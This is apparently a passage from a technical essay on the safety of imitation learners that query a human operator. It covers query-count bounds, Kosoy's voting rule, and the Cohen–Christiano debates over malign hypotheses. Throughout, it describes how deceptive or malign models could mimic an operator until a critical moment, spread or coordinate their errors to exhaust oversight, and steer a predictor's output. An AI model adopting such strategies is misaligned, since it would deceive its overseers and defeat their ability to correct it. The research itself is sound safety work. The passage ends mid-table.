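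The measurements could be too high or too low. They could be too high because every code gives only an upper limit, and a better code might be shorter. Qiu and colleagues expect substantial gains from better teachers, and note that their code still includes information that the model learned early and later forgot. They also found that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss. The measurements could be too low because a language model only approximates the people whose writing it learned from, while w is the weight of a hypothesis that matches the demonstrator exactly. A person who only opens and shuts a gate may be much simpler to describe than a person who writes, but the exact rule could depend on anything that affects her judgement.

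A description length of a billion bits still allows a useful guarantee about average loss. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. The expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss, which is about 2. (A nat is 1.44 bits, and random guessing would lose about 11 nats per token.) At 1 bit per parameter, the same formula gives about 0.7 nats, not counting any loss caused by the compression. The bound is this low because it depends on the description length relative to the amount of data. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and 0.7 nats on each adds up to 14 billion nats. At 100 bits per failure, as in the earlier example of the malign groups, that would be enough for about 200 million failures.

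### Watching before acting

To address the low values of w, Cohen and colleagues propose that the imitator watch the demonstrator make a number of decisions before it acts. The designers can then treat the posterior weight of the correct hypothesis as the new w and apply the theorems from that point on. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and the other half confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the correct one. As long as a large share of the hypotheses keep making wrong predictions, w grows exponentially. In the worst case, only one hypothesis disagrees with the demonstrator in the first step, another in the second, and so on, so each observation raises w only very slightly.

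Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally weighted hypotheses about the operator. About a billion of them ($2^{30}$) match her behavior perfectly until some particular day, different for each hypothesis, and the rest are right about half of the time. Each hour of watching her eliminates about half of those remaining in the second group. After about 100 hours, hardly any of them are left, and the true hypothesis's weight w has risen from $2^{-100}$ to about $2^{-30}$. The worst-case number of questions has fallen from about $10^{30}$ to about a billion, but the quartic bound for the new w is still $6 \times 10^{43}$. Another thousand hours of watching would change neither number unless one of those particular days came up.

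In the 2021 discussion, Cohen called Christiano's case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. He asked Christiano to imagine that the imitator's first observation was the paragraph Cohen was writing. He thought that at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the correct one would have predicted something else, so this observation would rule them out. As long as each observation keeps ruling out at least half of those that remain, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen wasn't convinced that this phase would ever end, but he was more confident that learning would begin this way.

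A choice between two actions provides at most one bit of information on average, so a demonstrator would have to make hourly decisions about the gate for at least 114,000 years to provide a billion bits. Text provides information faster, but the language model with a billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to learn its billion bits. A demonstrator who wrote 10,000 words a day for 50 years would produce only about 180 million words, so most of the evidence would have to come from other people's writing. The theorems permit this, because they hold for any prior that gives the correct hypothesis some weight, including one that designers built from other data. But nobody knows how much weight such a prior would give the correct model of this particular demonstrator.

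Christiano accepted that the dependence would be logarithmic "for a while", but replied that the theorem about queries helps less if the designers are mostly relying on this phase, because the argument for safety then depends on a step that nobody has proved. He thought that step was worth formalizing, "since that's the step that we need to be correct". Cohen agreed, but warned that it might be very hard to formalize without simply translating his English argument into mathematics and calling it "Assumption 2".

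Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether the phase ends. Christiano said that it must end if there are any malign hypotheses. The original dam example supports him, because watching the operator soon ruled out Coin and Open but did not count against Switch until hour 1,000. Cohen's fallback was that the weight ratio m/w would then be what matters, and that it might be far more favourable than $2^{10^{14}}$.

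### Hypotheses that are almost correct

Perhaps w is so small because it counts only a single hypothesis. An enormous number of parameter settings can give a neural network nearly the same behaviour, and for most purposes any of them would do. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, turn this observation into a bound. They consider a Bayesian mixture and compare its log loss with that of someone who knows the correct hypothesis. Over n rounds, the expected difference is at most

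$$n\,\varepsilon^2 + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\varepsilon},$$

where $w_\varepsilon$ is the total prior weight of all hypotheses whose KL divergence from the correct one is at most $\varepsilon^2$ bits per round, on average. The earlier proof for the mixture kept only the correct hypothesis's term in the weighted sum. This proof keeps the terms of all the hypotheses close to it. The bound holds for every ε, so one can choose the value that makes it smallest.

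The improvement can be large. If the correct hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ but its close neighbours together have $2^{-1{,}000}$, the second term falls from a million bits to a thousand. Feder and colleagues use this to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still learn well. In many directions in parameter space, a small change barely affects the predictions. In one of their theorems, the bound depends mainly on the number of directions in which a small change matters more, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

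The problem for safety is that "close" means close on average. Suppose the correct hypothesis takes a million bits to describe, and a group of malign hypotheses has a total weight of $2^{-600{,}000}$. Each malign hypothesis matches the operator perfectly for a million hours, except in one critical hour when it gives the right action a probability of $2^{-100}$. Its divergence from the correct hypothesis is 100 bits in total, or 0.0001 bits an hour, so it counts as a close neighbour if $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001. The bound on the extra loss then falls from 1,000,000 bits to 600,100. The malign hypotheses make the operator easier to predict on average, but the last 100 bits of the bound allow a mistake in the critical hour that could cause a flood.

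Feder and colleagues recognize that a good average doesn't ensure a good forecast in every round. They note that if the second half of the data is unrelated to the first, no learner can be expected to predict well right after the change. They think it reasonable to assume that real systems are stationary, so that predictions only improve over time. But in the dam example, the operator never changes her behaviour, and the mixture's forecast still gets much worse in hour 1,000. A rival hypothesis causes this, and no assumption about the operator removes that hypothesis.

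It might work better to count only the hypotheses that stay close to the correct one on every input, including rare ones. This would exclude the malign group, and the total would still be at least w. Something similar may be true of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the class rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but their theorems don't cover approximately correct hypotheses.

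The size of this stricter weight can't be inferred from the measured description lengths, because the student in requential coding only has to match its teacher closely on texts the teacher is likely to produce. It could differ badly from the teacher on a text that almost never comes up. For a million questions to be enough, hypotheses that are safe on every input would also have to make up about one millionth of the entire prior, which is enormous by the standards of these measurements.

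### Setting α without knowing w

The designers have to set α below a w that they can only estimate, and the estimate has to be extremely accurate. Suppose they believe the correct hypothesis has a description of a billion bits, and they set α to a hundredth of the corresponding weight. If the description is actually seven bits longer, w is 128 times smaller than they thought. The ratio α/w is then 1.28, and the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the correct hypothesis stays in the top set is −0.28, which guarantees nothing. No measurement of a description length comes close to an accuracy of seven bits in a billion. In the formula Qiu and colleagues use to calculate code lengths, the fixed overhead alone is about five bits per training step.

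The designers could leave a safety margin instead. To allow for an error of 1 percent, they have to halve α another 10 million times, and each halving multiplies the proven bound on queries by eight. The actual number of queries might be much lower. At the imaginary travel agency, halving α would have added only about nine questions, and at that rate the margin would add about 90 million. The imitator may also need too much computation, because it may have to compare the predictions of as many as 1/α hypotheses before each action. Even for a description of 100 bits, that could mean more than $10^{32}$ hypotheses.

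Trial and error is a poor way to find α. If α is too high and the correct hypothesis has dropped out, the remaining hypotheses may agree for years. The imitator then asks few questions and acts just as the operator would. The designers would see the same behavior if they had chosen α well. If α is low enough, the program may keep interrupting the operator with questions that look pointless, because the majority is right nearly every time. The obvious way to stop the interruptions is to raise α. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen imagined agents inside a malign hypothesis who realize that α is too low for them to succeed, and who keep predicting correctly in the hope that the operators will quietly raise it after the billionth question.

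## Counting questions by the share of malign hypotheses

Many of the hypotheses that make Cohen's imitator ask questions are wrong about the operator but contain no agent planning to do harm. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a rule that lets the program overrule such hypotheses without asking. The program asks only about disagreements that malign hypotheses might have enough weight to decide. The number of questions then depends mainly on the weight ratio m/w, and only logarithmically on how small the weights are.

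### Asking only when the vote is close

Kosoy's sketch has two actions, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The designers know that the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w (Kosoy's δ) and that all malign hypotheses together have at most m (Kosoy's ε). The program first discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. Each remaining hypothesis keeps its prior weight until one of the operator's answers contradicts it, and the program never rescales the weights to add up to 1.

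Each hour the program adds up the surviving weight behind each action:

- If one action leads by more than m, it takes that action.
- If all the surviving hypotheses predict the same action, it takes that action.
- Otherwise it asks the operator.

In the dam example without Coin, which doesn't predict a definite action, Shut has a weight of 1/4, and Open and Switch have 1/8 each. Switch is the only malign hypothesis, so m is 1/8, and the designers know that the correct hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/8. In each of the first 999 hours, Shut and Switch together outweigh Open by 3/8 to 1/8. The difference of 1/4 is more than m, so the program leaves the gate shut without asking. In hour 1,000, Switch also predicts opening the gate, so the two actions are tied at 1/4 each. The program asks, the operator leaves the gate shut, and only the correct hypothesis remains. If Cohen's imitator were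 cautious enough to include all three hypotheses, it would ask twice, in hour 1 because of Open and in hour 1,000 because of Switch.

In a reply to Kosoy under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen explained why a large lead is enough. The malign hypotheses together contribute at most m, so if "shut" leads by more than m, it would still lead without them. The program therefore does what it would have done with no malign hypotheses.

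If m is 0, the rule is an ordinary majority vote that asks only when there is a tie. If m is 1, no lead is large enough, so the program asks whenever there is any disagreement, much as a very cautious imitator does. Where the program falls between these extremes depends on the designers' estimate of m.

### Halving, then one at a time

Let S be the total surviving weight. When the program asks, neither side leads by more than m, so the heavier side has at most (S + m)/2. The answer eliminates one side, and the weight S′ that remains therefore satisfies

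$$S' \le \frac{S+m}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad S'-m \le \frac{S-m}{2}.$$

Each question at least halves the amount by which the surviving weight S exceeds m. Since S is at most 1 at the start, it is at most $m + 2^{-n}$ after n questions. About $\log_2(1/m)$ questions are enough to bring S down to 2m, and a few more bring it close to m.

At that point the halving can stop. No side can lead by more than m when the total is only m, so a single dissenting hypothesis is enough to make the program ask. But there aren't many hypotheses left. Each has a weight of at least w, so there are only about m/w of them, and every answer removes at least one, because the program asks only when both actions have some support. The total is therefore roughly

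$$\log_2\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}.$$

This proof is complete when there are two actions and every hypothesis is a fixed rule. It also shows why the program has to discard hypotheses with weight below w. Otherwise, an infinite list of ever lighter hypotheses could make it ask questions forever.

Suppose m is $2^{-10}$ and w is $2^{-20}$. After 20 questions, at most 1,024 hypotheses are left, and removing the wrong ones takes at most 1,023 more questions, for a total of at most 1,043. An imitator that asked about every disagreement might need a million. If m/w is $2^{100}$ instead, the maximum number of questions needed to remove the wrong hypotheses rises to about $10^{30}$.

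| Bits in the correct hypothesis | m/w | Questions while halving | Questions one at a time | Limit if every disagreement leads to a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2^{10}$ | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 120 | $2^{100}$ | 20 | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{36}$ |
| 1 billion | $2^{10}$ | about 1 billion | about 1,000 | about $10^{301{,}000{,}000}$ |
| 1 billion | $2^{100}$ | about 1 billion | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{301{,}000{,}000}$ |

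The third row is the best case for Kosoy's rule. The earlier bounds would be useless for a demonstrator who takes a billion bits to describe, but this rule needs about a billion questions. Most of those questions come in the halving stage, where watching the demonstrator beforehand can replace many of them. Watching helps much less in the one-at-a-time stage.

The second term can't be improved for this rule. Suppose 1,023 malign hypotheses and the correct one each have weight w, and each malign hypothesis disagrees with the rest on a different day. The program then asks 1,023 questions, much as in Christiano's case of N dangerous decisions.

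### Four assumptions about safety

Kosoy listed what the rule takes for granted:

1. The correct hypothesis has at least a known prior weight, w.
2. The malign hypotheses together have at most a known prior weight, m.
3. A predictor that uses any part of the prior without malign hypotheses in it is safe.
4. If some behaviour is safe, asking the user at some point instead of making a prediction doesn't make it unsafe.

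She said that finding the two weights is "not easy", but was fairly sure that any alignment method would need parameters of this kind. As with α, an error in w is dangerous in one direction only. If the designers set w too high, the program may throw out the correct hypothesis before the first hour. Setting it too low may only make the program ask more questions, though the earlier safety margin of 1 percent on a billion bits would multiply the worst-case number of questions by $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$. For m, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, which can let malign hypotheses decide a vote. An estimate that is too high leads to more questions.

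The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which Kosoy called plausible on its face but wanted to justify formally. In the example of the gauge with 1,024 marks, suppose the operator really waits for mark 900. When the water is at mark 600, 600 of the hypotheses predict "open" and 424 predict "shut", so "open" leads by about 0.17. If m is 0.01, the program opens the gate without asking, 300 marks too early, even though no malign hypothesis contributed to the mistake. The program gets no answer when it acts by itself, so it doesn't learn from the mistake and opens the gate again the next time the water is at mark 600.

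So the limit on questions doesn't limit mistakes. If someone showed the program what the operator would have done each time, the old argument for majority votes would limit it to ten mistakes here. Without that feedback, the assumption has to cover a non-malign error that the program may repeat for years. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the program watch the operator until the ordinary disagreements have mostly disappeared.

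Kosoy had noticed another difficulty before she wrote down the rule. She first thought of assuming that following any non-malign hypothesis is safe at any given moment, but added that "this is cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

A vote can produce exactly such a sequence. Suppose that two hours of open gate in a day do no harm and three hours flood the valley road. Three honest hypotheses with a weight of 0.3 each have the operator working to a fixed timetable:

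| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable A | open | open | shut |
| Timetable B | shut | open | open |
| Timetable C | open | shut | open |
| Weight for "open" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Malign hypotheses have the remaining 0.1. Even if they all vote "shut", "open" leads by 0.2 every hour, which is more than m. The program opens the gate for all three hours and floods the road, although every honest hypothesis would have kept it dry. Hypotheses in which the operator checks how much water has already gone through would prevent this. The final version of Kosoy's assumption is about the whole predictor, not single steps, so it formally rules this case out, but it does so by assuming that votes among honest hypotheses never go wrong in this way.

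Kosoy's suggested fix was to assume that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that it takes many extra bits to describe even given a description of her. That assumption would hold for an elaborate plot, but it doesn't hold for this dam, where the dangerous strategy of opening the gate every hour is easy to describe.

She also pointed out that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. For example, the operator might always warn the anglers below the dam on her way to open the gate. A hypothesis could correctly predict that she will open it, but if the program opened it for her, the anglers would get no warning and someone could drown.

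Kosoy set aside the fourth assumption after saying that people "can and should" question it. The assumption is reasonable when waiting is harmless. But if the gate has to open within ten minutes and the operator takes half an hour to answer, asking is dangerous. Malign hypotheses could cause that delay without winning the vote, just by keeping the lead below m at the right moment.

### What Christiano accepted, and what he thought remained

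Christiano agreed that the rule "settles the query complexity question for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans". For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, because malign hypotheses could then work through small shifts in probability. A ratio of $2^{10}$ would mean about a million questions, and a ratio of $2^{100}$ would mean about $10^{60}$.

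He gave no derivation, but squares are common in problems like this. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, and halving the difference quadruples that number. A hypothesis that gives an open gate a probability of 2 percent, when the correct figure is 1 percent, could take a long time to rule out.

Kosoy was fairly sure that allowing for randomness was mostly a technical complication, but Cohen was less sure. A sequence of zeros and ones that tends to zero has a finite sum, because it is zero from some point on. Probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, as in the earlier example of an imitator that asks questions less and less often but never stops. Cohen said only that this sometimes causes trouble when people extend results to allow for randomness, not that it would break Kosoy's argument. *Consensus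 Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a later rule for models with probabilities. The rule draws an output from the average of k models, tends to reject it if the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it are small, and abstains after too many rejections.

Christiano named three problems that would remain even if the count were right. One is the size of the ratio, to which he assigned a significant probability of being $2^{100}$ or more. Whether it is that large depends on how short a malign program can be compared with a faithful model of the demonstrator.

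Another problem is the amount of computation required. Christiano thought that training a neural network resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's rule needs the votes of all the surviving hypotheses. Christiano estimated that this multiplies the computation by m/w, so a ratio of $2^{10}$ would mean running about a thousand models for every decision instead of one. A company with a dam might accept that, but few could pay a thousand times as much to run a large language model.

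Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can probably track several plausible hypotheses without running every one. Her evidence was that the malign hypothesis must itself be an efficient program, yet it somehow takes account of two hypotheses, one for its own world and one for the world it is attacking. She also suggested training a second model to give the opposite prediction each time, and comparing how quickly the two models converge or how large their weights become. The search needn't find every hypothesis as long as it finds the correct one. For that she wanted a principle that if a search finds one hypothesis, and that hypothesis has in some sense found another, then the search has found the other too, but she didn't know how to prove it.

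Christiano asked whether anyone had an idea how to write such an algorithm. He thought the agents inside the malign hypothesis might have an easier job than the designers, since the agents only have to think about a short list of possibilities, whereas the designers need a search broad enough to find all of them. Kosoy had many ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution.

The last problem he raised was that all the aligned systems might stop and wait at the same time. The count of questions assumes that each answer arrives before the next decision. Suppose 10,000 dams run the same program, and one hypothesis's predictions start to differ from the others' during a storm. A single answer would have ruled that hypothesis out, but the dams may send 10,000 questions in one night, which is too many for a person who could easily have answered them over a few years.

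Christiano had earlier proposed oversight that would be especially vulnerable to this. His essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, hosted on Arbital, describes machines that consult a person on perhaps 0.001 percent of their decisions and otherwise do what they predict the person would have told them. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines, as long as they didn't all need real answers at once. A safeguard can easily make them all need answers at once. *Synthesizing training data*, also on Arbital, considers a system that stops whenever it is more than 99 percent confident that an observation didn't come from its training data. Training data always come from earlier days, so the system would reject anything with today's date on it, and every machine that could see the date would stop.

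Kosoy thought the designers could leave this problem to the AI. They would start with one AI project to research how the world should be organized, rather than with trillions of robots under this kind of oversight, and she expected the project to find a better answer than people could. A single research project can presumably wait for its answers more easily than a fleet of machines in a storm.

### Would malign hypotheses all choose the same hour?

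The term m/w is a worst case in which each malign hypothesis errs in a different hour. Cohen doubted that this would happen. If agents inside a hypothesis choose when to mislead, they should prefer moments when a wrong action benefits them most, and many of them will prefer the same moments. If a thousand malign hypotheses all first err on the night of the worst flood of the century, the program asks one question that night and the answer eliminates them all.

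Giving a single malign hypothesis more weight doesn't add questions either. Cohen pointed out that if one malign hypothesis has n times the weight of the correct one, stopping it still takes one question, not n. In the earlier table of 10,000 groups, Group 1 had $2^{100}$ times as much weight as everything after it, and one answer would have removed it. A high ratio of malign weight to correct weight can require many questions because it leaves room for many separate malign hypotheses.

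Christiano replied that there would be that many malign hypotheses. If a malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, adding arbitrary bits to it gives about $2^{100}$ malign hypotheses that are all still shorter. Cohen accepted this. But if the added bits do nothing, the copies all err in the same hour, and one answer removes them. They cause separate questions only if the bits change when they err. Twenty bits are enough to pick out any hour in more than a century, so with 100 bits to spare, the program could have to ask every hour for as long as the dam stood. It would never reach $10^{30}$ questions, because the dam would not stand for that many hours.

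So the count depends on what the agents would choose. Cohen argued that spreading the errors out is a public good among malign hypotheses, because it uses up the operator's patience, which benefits whichever hypotheses are still waiting when it runs out. A hypothesis that moves to a less important hour for this purpose makes a sacrifice without benefiting from it.

Christiano thought a competent agent would avoid crowded hours out of self-interest, because misleading the program makes sense only if there is some chance that it won't ask. If the program is 99.99 percent certain to ask on the night of the great flood, an agent should choose that night only if it is worth 10,000 times as much as a quiet hour in which an error would surely succeed. Cohen compared the agents to firms, which compete away their profits even though they would all prefer not to. Christiano answered that in this case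 there are more countries to sell in than there are firms. The firms won't all crowd into the most attractive country until nobody makes money there, because any country with some profit left is a better place to sell.

Christiano then generalized this into an argument about budgets. In the dam example, suppose that the designers will tolerate 1,000 questions on average and that there are 2,000 competent malign hypotheses. Over the 2,000 hours in which a wrong action would do the most harm, the probabilities of a question add up to at most 1,000, so in at least one of those hours the probability is a half or less. Agents who recognized that hour could err in it and succeed at least half of the time. The designers should therefore expect to lose at least half of whatever is at stake in the 2,000th most dangerous hour. (Christiano's own figures were a billion questions and two billion hypotheses.)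 That loss is small if the hour is a dry afternoon in August, but not for a system that makes thousands of dangerous decisions every day.

Christiano said that his argument wasn't totally formal, and that he would still have to show that no single hypothesis has much influence on when the program asks a question. Cohen rejected this step. In Cohen's scheme, the hypotheses make their predictions first, and the program asks because one of them differs from the others. The agents therefore can't find an hour in advance when the program won't ask. Whichever hour they pick, their choice triggers a question, provided that α is low enough to keep the correct hypothesis in the top set. Cohen thought that agents who understood this would have to settle for very little. For example, if the operator might release water either in the morning or in the evening, they could make the option they dislike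 a bit less likely.

Cohen and Christiano seem to assume different things about the budget. Cohen's guarantee holds only if the program keeps asking as long as hypotheses in the top set disagree, whereas Christiano fixed the number of questions in advance. A program that stopped at 1,000 would lose the guarantee, and one that kept asking wouldn't meet Christiano's condition. Cohen said he thinks about the long-run share of hours with a question, not the total. By that standard, the designers could count an attack that comes a century late as a success if it still leads to a question. Neither proved anything about when malign hypotheses would err.

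### Cooperation among malign hypotheses

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked why the malign hypotheses shouldn't coordinate. If they could agree to spread out their errors, Cohen's public-good argument would fail. Cohen replied that they never interact and get only one attempt each. If two of them cooperate, a third benefits just as much without doing its part, and selfish hypotheses like this certainly exist, because one can write them down. To cooperate at all, a hypothesis would have to help the selfish ones too, which he thought would be a mistake under any decision theory.

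Hubinger answered that one can also write down cooperators, which should outlast the selfish hypotheses because those err early and drop out. Cohen objected that if cooperators exist only because someone could write them down, and don't arise naturally in simple simulated worlds, they need extra bits and so have much less weight. He also doubted that cooperators would win by lasting longer. He compared them to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen, while impatient people eat it when it is almost ripe.

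Hubinger also described a worse form of cooperation, in which the malign hypotheses imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the program no longer consults the correct hypothesis, and then all err together. But perfect imitation doesn't help them reach that point, just as Switch gained nothing on Shut in 999 hours. Cohen answered that with a low enough α they never reach it, and with a high α they reach it quickly. He thought it was still an open question how long it would take for questions to become rare.

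A commenter called Ofer suggested that agents in different malign hypotheses might not need to coordinate if they wanted similar things. Agents with a 0.1 percent chance of taking control themselves might prefer that agents in another malign hypothesis do so, if the designers would otherwise probably end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon. He expected the hypotheses whose agents reasoned this way to have much less total weight, because agents from one simulated world would probably find almost nothing of value in a world that agents from another had taken over.

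Cooperation among malign hypotheses matters less under Kosoy's rule than it does in this debate. The limit m already covers their combined weight, so even if they all vote the same way at the same time, they can't make the program take an action that the other hypotheses would have voted down. They can raise the number of questions to the proven maximum by spreading out their errors perfectly, but not beyond it.

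## Whether malign hypotheses outweigh the correct one

Under a simplicity prior every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a dispute about the ratio m/w is really about a difference in length. Take the shortest program that predicts the operator faithfully, and the shortest malign program that can pass for it until some critical hour. If the malign program is g bits shorter and has most of the malign weight, then

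$$\frac{m}{w} \approx 2^{g}.$$

The ratio is about a thousand when g is 10 and about $10^{30}$ when g is 100. Under Kosoy's rule, the larger ratio would require far more questions than any operator could answer. If the faithful program is shorter, g is negative, and all the malign hypotheses together weigh less than the correct one.

### A hundred bits in a trillion

Christiano thought a g of 100 would be unsurprising. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he saw no reason why two programs that do such different things should match that closely. He made an exception for models whose skills are cleanly separate from their values, because the faithful and the malign program could then share nearly all of the trillion bits and differ only in a short passage about what the skills are for.

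Padding doesn't increase g. He points out that 100 spare bits allow about $2^{100}$ malign variants, but each has about $2^{-100}$ of the original's weight, so together they weigh about as much as the original did. Padding does affect how many separate hypotheses the operator may have to rule out.

Cohen's best guess was that g is negative. A malign program has to predict what the operator will do and also determine when and how to depart from that. Removing the part that determines the departures would leave a shorter program that is a faithful model. Switch fits this description, since it is Shut with a date added.

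Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it. A program might run a short recipe, then run the output as a second program, which could take many more bits to write out directly. Cohen answered that if some clever reasoning allows a shorter description of the operator, the designers' hypothesis class should also contain that reasoning without the malice. Christiano said he spent most of his time on this step. The recipe might consist of simple physical laws that, after billions of simulated years, produce someone who wants something and studies the operator in order to get it. No single line produces the deception, so removing the motive while keeping the study of the operator would mean adding code rather than deleting it.

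If Cohen was right, designers could use the shortest hypothesis and the problem would disappear. He said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. Christiano thought this view was clearly wrong for very large hypothesis classes and probably wrong for smaller models, though he wanted someone to think more seriously about the smaller models.

They also differed on how large g might be if it were positive. Christiano wondered whether the malign program would be shorter by 0.01 percent or by 0.00000001 percent. For a program of a trillion bits, those differences are 100 million bits and 100 bits. Cohen imagined normally distributed noise in the number of bits. If that noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten bits, the ratio would exceed a million only about one time in forty.

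Cohen also argued by regress. If a malign model usually beats the honest model of our world, then on data generated by that malign model, a second malign model should beat the honest model of the first, and so on without end, which seems absurd. Christiano answered that this advantage arises only once. The first malign model wins because the agents inside it replace the designers' poor prior with a better one and so find the truth sooner. There is no reason to expect a second improvement of the same kind.

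Hubinger has compared models by the complexity of their goals. Suppose that two models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, and differ only in how long their goals take to specify. The faithful model needs a goal that picks out what its trainers wanted. The deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to specify, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. This favours the deceptive model even when skills and values are separate, the case Christiano treated as an exception. But the difference might be only a few bits if the knowledge of the world already contains a good concept of what the trainers wanted.

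### Simulated reasoners as cheap predictors

Christiano argued for a large g in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, Solomonoff's simplicity prior over all programs. He imagined people who attach a camera to an AI in 2020, feed the camera's bits to a predictor with this prior, and use its forecasts to make important decisions.

The obvious hypothesis simulates our universe and reads the camera's data from the simulation. The laws of physics may be quite short, but it takes many more bits to specify where in the universe the camera is and how its physical states become zeros and ones. Even picking out Earth among all the planets takes bits. Researchers call these instructions a bridge rule. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which develops an alternative to Solomonoff's method, notes that a bridge rule to a clump of dust in outer space is about as short as one to a computer. The universal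 prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on any hardware.

The malign hypothesis simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants predict ours accurately until they want to mislead us. Christiano expected that machines with only two to four states could probably run universes rich enough for life. If intelligent beings there learn that their physics is a very short program, they will realize that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior. They can then look for worlds where somebody relies on that prior for an important decision and work out what the sensors there would record. Finally, they can write that record into a part of their universe that a short program would read out.

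This can take fewer bits because the beings choose the camera themselves. A program that reads our physics directly has to specify one camera among everything else in the universe. The beings ignore places where nobody makes decisions, such as dust clouds and the insides of stars. In a later exchange, Christiano estimated that selecting by importance saves about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion. Specifying the camera then takes roughly the logarithm of the number of predictions the beings want to influence.

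They also know which programming language to target, since they care only about predictors whose language gives their own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, which saves them another 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which saves ten more. Christiano calls this kind of saving the anthropic update.

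Xu estimates how short a description of their universe could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written it in six bytes in one language. Xu allows eight more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a rule that reads a certain cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, a predictor used for an important decision will have observed at least a megabyte of facts about its situation.

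The sixteen-byte figure, though very small, is weaker evidence about g than it seems, because nobody has shown that any 64-cell pattern leads to intelligent life. The six-byte count also depends on using the language that best suits the Game of Life, so the malign program may be longer if a designer uses another language. The megabyte doesn't measure the length of the faithful hypothesis, which may also start from a few bytes of physics. The comparison depends on how many bits each program needs to get from its physics to this particular sensor.

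Designers could try to remove the advantage that the beings gain from language. Xu describes choosing the language according to very precise historical data, so that the beings would have to simulate our history in great detail to learn which one we used. If this worked, they would lose those 20 to 30 bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes, as a more general reply to the dependence on language, that predictors with different languages converge as data accumulate. That helps little here, because the forecasts from Shut and Switch also converge, but only after the hour that matters.

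### Guessing how the output works

In 2021 Cohen argued that beings inside a program have no way to control what it writes. In his formal version, the program is a machine that runs their universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on an output tape that nothing in their universe can read. For every machine that writes 1 at some point, there is an equally likely machine that writes 0. The beings can't learn which of the two they live in, however long they study their physics.

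In his example, a machine with ten internal states, an input tape and two work tapes, each with two symbols, can be in 80 situations, and in each it may write 0, 1 or nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The beings' observations don't favour any of these rules, so nobody, however intelligent, can pick the right one with a probability better than one in $10^{38}$.

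Christiano thought this left out the complexity of the faithful hypothesis's own output rule. None of those $3^{80}$ rules reads out a camera on Earth. A machine that did so would need many extra states to find the planet, the camera and the right memory cells, and only a tiny fraction of rules of that length do all this. So both sides need an unlikely output rule, but the beings can choose the most likely one that they can control. They might encode their message in the highest-energy particle collisions in their universe, in clumps of matter the size of stars, or in a quadrillion cameras, and they can do all of these at once, whereas the camera's owner built it without considering which programs would read it.

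He had a neat answer to the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the dam's sensor has recorded 0110 and the beings want the predictor to predict a 1 next. They send 01101. If their output channel reverses every digit, the program outputs 10010, which contradicts the record from the first digit, so that program has already lost all its weight. The remaining programs transmit the digits correctly and predict a 1.

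Cohen later withdrew part of the impossibility claim. If the beings write a 1,000-digit string somewhere in their world, they make the output a little more likely to contain that string, because outputs tend to have short descriptions relative to the world that produces them. He still expected their control to be slight and imprecise.

Cohen also doubted that the beings would try to mislead anyone. Their best evidence that they are being simulated is that their output has been right so far, so ending the simulation to mislead a stranger looks like suicide. Christiano replied that nobody needs to run the simulation, because it is enough that someone reasons about the prior. Cohen also objected that the beings in Christiano's story keep making arbitrary guesses and acting on them as if the guesses were certain. Each guess may take only a few bits, but together they replace most of what a sensible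 agent would do.

Christiano found the attempt attractive because such choices sacrifice so little weight. A civilization that isn't sure whether to try can decide at random, with a 1 percent chance of going ahead, and lose only about seven bits of weight. Small losses hardly matter to the beings when they are far ahead. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the faithful hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the total, and they still hold 99.8 percent after cutting their weight in half.

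### Cohen's estimates

Cohen then proposed a different comparison. The beings are useful as predictors because they consider only data that somebody will base an important decision on. A programmer could write that restriction directly into a program that contains no beings who could turn malign. Both programs must then specify one camera from the same list of important data, which adds the same length to each and cancels out. The remaining difference is the length needed to produce the list, which Cohen estimated numerically.

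| Part of the description | Bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals arise | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't started its output by then | 18 | 10–30 |
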